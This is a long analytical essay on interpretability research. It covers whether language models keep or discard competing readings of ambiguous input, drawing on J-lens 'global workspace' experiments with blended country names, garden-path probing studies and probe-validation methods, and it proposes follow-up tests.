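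This split resembles the one in brain responses at the threshold of awareness, but here it comes from differences between sentences, since the same sentence and $\alpha$ always produce the same vector. If one sentence switches to France at $\alpha = 0.48$ and another at 0.52, then $\alpha = 0.5$ gives France in the first and Japan in the second. When the switch is this sharp, small differences between sentences are enough to produce two groups, so the split adds little to the evidence for ignition.

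### The losing country

By the upper layers, one country has clearly won, but the share can't show whether the other has gone. Suppose France and Japan have separate, perpendicular directions of length 1, and a vector contains an amount $f$ of France and $j$ of Japan. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + f - j}{2}$$

| France ($f$) | Japan ($j$) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
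| 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The share depends only on the difference between the two amounts, so a share of 0.5 could mean that the vector contains both countries in full or neither. With a share of 1, the vector could still contain some Japan if it also contained more France than usual.

The lens readout doesn't fill this gap, because the paper reports the rank of whichever country ranks higher, so neither measure tracks the lower-ranked one. The recordings should still contain the missing information. Researchers could track the lower-ranked country's J-lens score through the layers and compare it with the score of a third country that was never in the mixture.

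A trace of Japan might also lie off the line between the two countries. In the worked example, the mixture's vector is (3, 3), which is a distance of 1 from (3.6, 2.2), the point on the line with a share of 0.4. If the model used the direction between those two points to record that Japan had been possible, the share would not reflect it.

Around the middle of the model, the J-space mostly represents one of the two countries, while the rest of the vector often still seems to be between the two. This is roughly what Baars's theory would predict if a losing reading survived outside the workspace. But by the middle of the workspace range, the rest of the vector has also switched to one country. This is evidence against the losing country staying at full strength in the upper layers, although a weaker trace could remain.

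The boundary of the J-space is also approximate. Removing the 16 strongest J-lens vectors might take away "Japan" and "Tokyo" but leave "sushi", which the analysis would then count as outside the J-space.

Later words can also get information about the losing country from the gap's low-layer vectors. Attention in a low layer reads these vectors at the word after the gap, and they still reflect the mixture because the switch at layer 38 doesn't erase them. In two of the models Ding patched, later words took the discarded parse of a garden-path sentence from the lower half of the network. Sonnet 4.5 might do the same with a losing country, but this is untested because the researchers recorded only the vectors at the gap.

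It is also unclear what makes the part of the vector outside the J-space settle on one reading. In the neuronal theory, the workspace selects a reading and then strengthens it elsewhere. The split appears later outside the J-space, which fits that order, but a common process could drive both parts and affect the J-space sooner. About 93% of the variation in a typical concept's vector lies outside the J-space, so the switch in the whole vector probably happens mostly there.

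Researchers could separate the two explanations by holding the two countries' J-lens values at a halfway point in every layer and checking whether the rest of the vector still settled on one country. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar in the experiment with sports and other categories. When they prevented the swapped item from entering the J-space, the small effect of the part of the vector outside it disappeared.

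### How many concepts fit at once

In workspace theory, readings compete because the workspace has little room. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position in the workspace range, but many of them belong to the same idea, so the J-space holds fewer separate ideas than active vectors. After the single word "shark", for example, the readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

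To count separate concepts, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in any layer of the workspace range. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at a time, and only one or two in a single layer. Older words dropped out as the list went on.

Lists from one category gave a very different result. After a few animals, nearly all 80 animals on the list appeared in the readout, including those the model hadn't read yet. The model was evidently representing the whole category rather than remembering each item. When colours followed eight animals, colour words took over the readout after a single colour. In longer lists with four categories, each category stayed for its whole block of 20 words and disappeared within a few words of the next block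 starting. New content seems to clear out the old, since words could otherwise last for many positions.

For an ambiguous word, this suggests that a reading may disappear from the J-space when the topic changes rather than after a fixed number of words. But the model can still attend to earlier positions, so a word that drops out of the current readout isn't lost.

In another test, the researchers asked the model to think about two things while it copied an unrelated sentence. The table shows how often the second thing was among the top ten tokens at positions where the first was also in the top ten. For the chance rate, the researchers took the second thing from a different prompt, which asked the model to think only about that.

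| What the model had in mind | Both at the same position | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Citrus fruits and farm animals | 46% | 53% |
| Citrus fruits and the answer to $3^2 - 2$ | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts shared positions about as often as expected by chance, but a concept and a computed answer rarely did. The answer still appeared somewhere in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the arithmetic was the only task.

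Part of the second result could come from using a top-ten list, because words about arithmetic can push fruit words out of the top ten even if the fruit words are as strong as before. Comparing each concept's strength instead of its rank would show how much of the exclusion is real.

The J-space can therefore hold two concepts at one position, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain why the model settles on only one country. France and Japan are alternatives for the same gap, whereas lemons and cows are responses to different requests. Baars's claim is about rival interpretations, which neither capacity test includes. A more relevant test would check whether "river" and "money" ever appear in the same layer's readout at an ambiguous "bank".

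The J-space can represent an answer that the model rejects. The researchers gave the model clues such as croissants and the Louvre, then asked it to name a country that the clues did *not* describe. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" in layers 38 to 54 made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake, though it could still name France correctly when asked to. The model apparently uses the representation of France to avoid saying "France". However, this task's instructions require the model to keep track of the wrong answer, and an ordinary ambiguous sentence doesn't.

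### Does the switch count as ignition?

Gurnee and colleagues report some competition for the J-space but say it is unclear whether this matches the sharp, competitive entry that the theory describes in the brain.

Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their commentary that "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated". They had discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing. They proposed testing for ignition by showing a model an image at different levels of contrast. If ignition occurs, the J-space should switch on at some threshold, while earlier layers respond gradually. At the threshold, the J-space should be strongly active in some runs and hardly active in others.

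After their first draft, they added a note about the mixing results but left the sentence about ignition in place. They write that the early layers represent the ambiguity and the J-space then quickly moves to an all-or-none choice. They also mention the arithmetic test and conclude that the model has a limited capacity that may or may not resemble the human one.

In their proposal, a faint image may fail to enter the workspace at all, whereas every mixture in the mixing test contains a good deal of at least one country. By layer 38, one country appears in the readout for every value of $\alpha$. The test shows that the model settles on one of two strong candidates, but not that a weak candidate stays out of the workspace. To test that, researchers could mix a country with a neutral input, such as the average of many words' vectors, and check whether the country suddenly enters the J-space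 as its proportion rises.

The test also measures vectors rather than answers. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens values of two countries and asked the model for facts such as the capital or the language. The answer changed to match the new country in 42 of 48 cases. The winning country in a mixture would therefore probably affect many kinds of answer, as broadcasting requires. The experiment doesn't show whether the losing country would affect any of them.

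Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, raise a more general doubt in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They accept that some of the model's representations are specially available for answers and reasoning, but they aren't yet convinced that these form one connected system, as a workspace would. Different representations might become available through separate mechanisms that have little influence on one another. The paper they discuss doesn't explain how information enters the J-space, as its authors acknowledge, so the mixing results can't show what the two countries are competing for.

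Butlin and colleagues also question the capacity figures. The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. If the model has a real workspace, that workspace may contain concepts the lens misses, which would make counts based on the lens too low. The lens could also miss a losing reading for the same reason, since a word like "sheepdog" may have no token of its own. The mixing test avoids this problem because the researchers chose countries whose names are single tokens.

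### Mixtures are not natural ambiguities

"Bank" has one input vector, which the model has processed many times with each meaning. No word has an input vector halfway between those of "France" and "Japan", and the model never processed such a vector in training. A mixture of the two is therefore more like a smudged word than a word with two meanings, and the model may restore it to the nearest country.

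In the mixing test, all the evidence for one country or the other is in the input vector at the gap, and the rest of the sentence fits either. With "the river bank", attention has to bring the evidence over from "river". The depth at which models best separate a natural homonym's meanings also varies from word to word, so there is little reason to expect "bank" to settle at layer 38 as well.

Researchers could blend the clue instead of the ambiguous word. In "the ___ bank", they could mix "river" with "savings", leave "bank" as it is, and record the vectors at "bank" as the blend shifts from one clue to the other. If these vectors switched sharply while the early layers changed smoothly, the result would apply to an ordinary ambiguous word.

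### Many small steps can look like a switch

A deep network might sharpen almost any mixture, with no need for a workspace. Suppose each layer makes the stronger candidate slightly more dominant, by turning a share $s$ into

$$s' = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

| Layers passed | Result of starting at 0.6 | Transition width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
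| 3 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Every layer in this example does the same thing, yet a smooth response becomes a sharp switch within four steps. The steep fall in width between layers 21 and 42 could arise in the same way. Janiak and colleagues found sharp boundaries in middle layers when they moved gradually from one input to another. Gurnee and colleagues cite this result as a parallel to ignition, but it could equally mean that such boundaries are a general property of these networks.

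Two details favour a more specific role for the J-space, though neither is decisive. First, its part of the vector switches more sharply than the rest. However, the feed-forward networks in the workspace range amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which could sharpen those directions sooner without any competition for a workspace. Second, the widths stop falling steeply after about layer 42, less than halfway through the model, but they may have reached their minimum by then.

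Mixtures of words such as "the" and "a" would be a useful control, since the choice between them is routine. If they switched just as sharply at the same depth, the switch would have little to do with the J-space. Researchers could also blend the vectors from the France and Japan runs at layer 60. The later layers should resolve this mixture if every layer sharpens the choice a little, but should leave it mixed if the choice depends on the layers around 38.

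### Tests on open models

Gurnee and colleagues have released code for the J-lens, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models. As part of the external commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the J-lens to Gemma-3-4b, a small open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the top word in the readout was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This shows that the J-lens can also reveal an unspoken intermediate idea in a much smaller model, but one prompt doesn't show that the model would switch between two mixed inputs.

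The mixing test would be simple to repeat on an open model. Computing the projection share requires only the input vectors and the vectors at each layer, so researchers could compare models of different sizes, and trained models with untrained ones, without fitting a J-lens.

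## What the different measurements can and cannot show

Most of these experiments measured different things, even when they used the same kind of sentence. The table lists the main ones.

| Study and input | Model | What the researchers measured | Two readings before disambiguation? | Where one took over | Losing reading sought afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aina and Linzen: garden-path openings | GPT-2 small, an LSTM | Sampled continuations | Yes, but only in the output | Mostly at the disambiguating word | Yes, in the output, where some traces remained |
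| Hanna and Mueller: garden-path openings | Pythia-70m | Features and a parse probe | On average, but not shown for any single sentence | No clear layer | No |
| Hanna and Mueller: complete sentences with questions | Gemma-2-2b | Features behind the answers | Not tested | Not tested | Partly, by altering earlier parse features |
| Ding: complete sentences, then a new fragment | 22 open models | Next-word preferences, patching | Not tested | Not measured by layer | Yes, and it affected the new fragment |
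| Scott and colleagues: words with two meanings | GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-32B | Differences between two uses, patching | Not tested | Uses differed most in the middle layers | No |
| Davis and van Schijndel: pronouns | GPT-2 XL, Transformer-XL | Similarity between pronoun and nouns | Not tested | Slight preference from layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL | No |
| Gurnee and colleagues: blended country names | Almost certainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Position between the two countries' vectors | Low layers followed the blend | About 38% of the way up | No |
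| Karamolegkou and colleagues: sentences that stay ambiguous | Llama-3, Gemma | A probe for ambiguity itself | Not tested | Nothing resolved them | No |

In these studies, only Aina and Linzen, using counts of generated text, checked the same model for two readings before the disambiguating word and for the rejected reading after it.

### Why parses coexist while blended countries resolve

Features for both parses are active in Pythia's upper layers, whereas in the Claude model a blend of France and Japan becomes one country less than halfway up the layers. Part of this apparent conflict may come from how the researchers counted.

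Hanna and Mueller counted a feature as active if its value was above zero, while *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured how close a vector was to either of two endpoints. The same vector could therefore contain both readings by the first method and look settled by the second. For example, if a vector contains the winning reading at full strength (1) and the losing one at 0.1, the first method counts both as present, but the second gives a share of (1 + 1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.95.

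Averaging could also create the conflict. If Gurnee and colleagues had published only the average share for their most ambiguous blends, their result would have looked much like Pythia's, even though their model settled on one country in most sentences. Pythia may also settle on one parse in each sentence.

If the conflict survives a sentence-by-sentence count on a common scale, I'd look first at the kind of ambiguity.

 

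Keeping both parses of an unfinished sentence helps a model predict the later words that will decide between them, whereas nothing later in "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" favours either country. Grammar may also have less to do with the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues sorted a model's features by how closely they matched a few J-lens vectors. Excluding features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15% matched closely enough to pass. The features furthest from the J-space mostly tracked grammar and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a piece of code. Subject and object detectors are probably among these, and a model could leave a parse undecided for longer if it doesn't compete for the J-space.

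The effect of model size is harder to assess. In the Claude model, the switch between countries sharpened over about a fifth of the layers. Pythia has six layers, so a fifth is roughly one layer, which may not be enough to choose a parse.

A model can settle on one reading even when the task doesn't force a choice. Predicting the word after a blended country doesn't require picking one country, just as predicting the word after "the bill" doesn't require picking one parse, yet the model settled on a single country. Its training may matter more here than the task's demands, since every country name it had processed stood for a single country.

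Researchers could separate these causes by changing one at a time. They could blend countries in Pythia, which would change the model but not the ambiguity. They could also apply the country test to a choice between parses by blending "rejected" and "arrived" in "After the politician ___ the bill" and measuring the share at "bill".

### How a probe can mislead

A probe trained to detect whether "the bill" is the object of "signed" may succeed because "signed" usually takes an object. In that case the probe detects a fact about the verb, and the model may not have parsed the sentence. The parse probe on Pythia must have relied on such facts about individual words when it had only the starting vectors.

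Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for a related problem, a probe that learns the task by itself. In a *control task*, researchers give every word a random label and keep it fixed in all sentences. "Signed" might always be A and "arrived" always B. These labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's *selectivity* is

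$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90% is weak evidence of what the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were often about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective. Hanna and Mueller used a small neural network as their parse probe.

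High selectivity doesn't rule out the shortcut with "signed", because the link between that verb and its objects is real, not randomly assigned. To rule it out, researchers need test sentences in which the same words have different parses.

Even a selective probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) therefore removed the information and checked whether the model's predictions changed. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, deleted the direction it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions. In their tests on BERT, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the property.

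A vector with two numbers is enough to show why. Let the vector at "bill" be $h = (2, 1)$, and let the probe read "object" along the direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The probe's score is $h \cdot w = 2$. Removing the direction gives

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w = (2, 1) - (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

Removing the probe's direction reduces its score to zero. If the model's preference for a comma depends on the direction (1, 0), the removal also lowers that preference from 2 to 0.8, so the model was using some of what the probe found. If the preference depends on (0.8, −0.6) instead, it stays at 1, even though the probe was just as successful as in the first case.

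Removal has its own problems. Later layers may compensate for it, and the deleted direction may also carry something unrelated that the model needs.

In the closest existing test, reported in an appendix, Hanna and Mueller switched off ten features at a time in Gemma and asked their comprehension questions again. Each sentence type had 48 questions, so one answer changes the score by about 2 percentage points.

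| Features switched off | Accuracy on NP/Z questions |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| NP/Z features for the wrong parse | 72.9% |
| NP/Z features for the correct parse | 70.9% |
| MV/RR features for the wrong parse | 79.2% |
| MV/RR features for the correct parse | 60.4% |

Switching off the NP/Z features changed the score by at most one answer. Switching off features from a different type of sentence changed it more, and in the direction expected if those features carried information about the parse. (The paper's text describes the last change as an increase, but its table shows a fall.) With so few questions, this larger effect could be noise, especially since switching off the NP/S features for the correct parse raised the score to 75%. It is still a reason not to conclude that Gemma's answers are independent of the parse.

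### Ambiguity that probes detect and models don't report

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared what probes detect with what models answer. They made 1,529 test items from 40 originals, such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either person could have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings. The grammar also allows both readings with "book", but people don't use books to see, so the researchers labelled that version unambiguous.

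Four models of about 7 billion parameters were asked whether each item was ambiguous, using eight prompts. The phonological items are pairs that sound alike, such as "We'll meet again" and "Whale meat again".

| Accuracy of the models' answers | Syntactic | Lexical | Phonological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 43.6% | 49.1% | 78.1% |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 36.0% | 40.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3 | 46.2% | 36.0% | 69.7% |
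| Gemma | 52.5% | 26.8% | 24.7% |

Gemma answered "yes" to almost everything. About half of the syntactic items are ambiguous, so its score of 52.5% on those items is not evidence that it can detect ambiguity.

Probes did much better. At the last noun, a linear probe in layer 6 was right 83% of the time for Llama-3 and 93% for Gemma, and accuracy rose in later layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy in layer 6 was only 45% for Llama-3 and 55% for Gemma, but it reached about 90% in the late layers, so the information had apparently reached that position by then.

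However, the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The probes used only 142 variants of the telescope sentence, while the prompts covered every item. The paper also reports no control task.

The probes' results at the start of the sentence suggest that they relied on clues other than ambiguity. Whether the telescope sentence is ambiguous depends on words after "saw", which can't affect the vectors at "man" or "saw" in a left-to-right model. Yet probes at the first noun and verb were right 60% to 69% of the time. If the two labels were about equally common, these probes must have used the subject as a clue. The researchers labelled sentences with random substitutions unambiguous, and some of these had odd subjects such as "the mug". A probe at the last noun could also learn to separate ordinary sentences from odd ones.

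Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that probes fail on the starting vectors, before context has been added, but this doesn't rule out the shortcut. At "man" or "mug", the higher layers have no useful context from the sentence either, so the probe's improvement there probably comes from the same word information in a form that is easier to read.

Even a probe that identified ambiguous sentences perfectly wouldn't show that a model represents both readings, because a single number could mark a sentence as ambiguous without recording what either reading is. A vector could also contain both readings with nothing to mark them as rivals. Hanna and Mueller make the same distinction between representing an ambiguity and recognising it, and leave recognition to later work.

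Qwen correctly gave both readings of the telescope sentence when asked. It also called "The man saw the woman with the suitcase" ambiguous, but the two readings it gave were hardly different: a woman carrying a suitcase and a woman with a suitcase near her. So its "yes" for the suitcase sentence did not depend on having two parses.

Workspace theory treats report as a main sign of access, so information that a probe can read but the model can't report, even when asked directly, looks like information outside the workspace. If a question could bring that information into use, it would fit the preconscious category better than the subliminal one, but here most answers were poor even though the question was in the prompt.

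But a model can also answer poorly for other reasons. It has to understand the question, apply the researchers' standard of ambiguity and answer in the required format. "The man saw the woman with the book" has two grammatical parses, so a model that calls it ambiguous may be using a different standard from the researchers'. A bias towards answering "yes" could also hide information that is otherwise available.

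Gurnee and colleagues more clearly separated what a model encodes from what it is ready to report. When a model had to continue a passage in British spelling, it wrote "colour", but the name of the dialect rarely or never appeared in the J-lens readout. When they asked it to name the dialect, the name appeared at several positions. The model used the dialect information in both cases, and the question changed only whether the dialect's name entered the J-space.

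They also found the reverse when they told a model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python. The instruction made "python" much stronger in the J-space but hardly affected a probe that distinguished the two languages using the rest of the vector. The word "ambiguous" in a readout would therefore be weak evidence that the model had represented either reading.

### A test for a surviving losing reading

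A direct test could use "While Anna dressed the baby smiled", where the losing reading is that Anna dressed the baby. Verbs like "dressed" are better here than verbs like "hunted" because they leave less room for inference.

Researchers would first train a probe at "smiled" to detect whether the baby is the object of "dressed". The training sentences must be unambiguous and must vary in who smiles. Otherwise the probe might classify the baby as not being the object of "dressed" just because it is the subject of "smiled".

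| | The baby smiles | Anna smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Anna dresses the baby | Anna dressed the baby that smiled | Anna dressed the baby and smiled |
| Anna dresses herself | Anna dressed and the baby smiled | Anna dressed near the baby and smiled |

Small words such as "that" and "near" could reveal the answer to the probe, so each cell needs several constructions. The test should use verbs and nouns that are new to the probe, and a control task should measure how much the probe can memorise. A second probe, trained separately, would detect whether the model represents the baby as smiling. Using a separate probe for each relation allows both scores to be high for the same sentence, which is impossible with a single probe that chooses between parses.

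The next step is to apply the probes at "smiled" and every later word, but not at "the baby", where the vectors are already fixed. The obvious control is "While Anna dressed, the baby smiled", which was never ambiguous, but it adds a comma. Ding's comparison with "slept" solves this. Suppose the average object scores are these:

| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| "dressed" | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "slept" | 0.20 | 0.15 |

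The trace of the losing reading is (0.50 − 0.20) − (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.20. Without the "slept" sentences, the estimate would be 0.25, part of which comes from the missing comma. Researchers should publish the scores for individual sentences.

Finally, they would remove the object direction from "smiled" onwards and ask, "Did Anna dress the baby?" If the trace affects the answer, wrong "yes" answers should become less common, while answers to "Did the baby smile?" should stay the same. Removing a random direction should change neither answer. Removing the object direction should also lower the model's confidence in "yes" for "Anna dressed the baby and smiled", where "yes" is correct. If it doesn't, the model may not use that direction for answering, and finding no effect in the garden-path sentence would be only weak evidence that the trace doesn't affect the answer.

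The model can still attend to "the baby" when it answers, so researchers should repeat the removal at that position alone and at both positions. If wrong answers fall only when they remove the direction at "the baby", the model is retrieving an old vector rather than carrying the losing reading forward. Next-word predictions after each removal would show whether the trace affects routine processing but not answers, which is possible under Baars's theory.

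The model has to answer ordinary questions reliably, which rules out Pythia-70m. The test also needs far more than 48 questions, because a removal that corrected one wrong answer in twenty would change only two or three answers out of 48.
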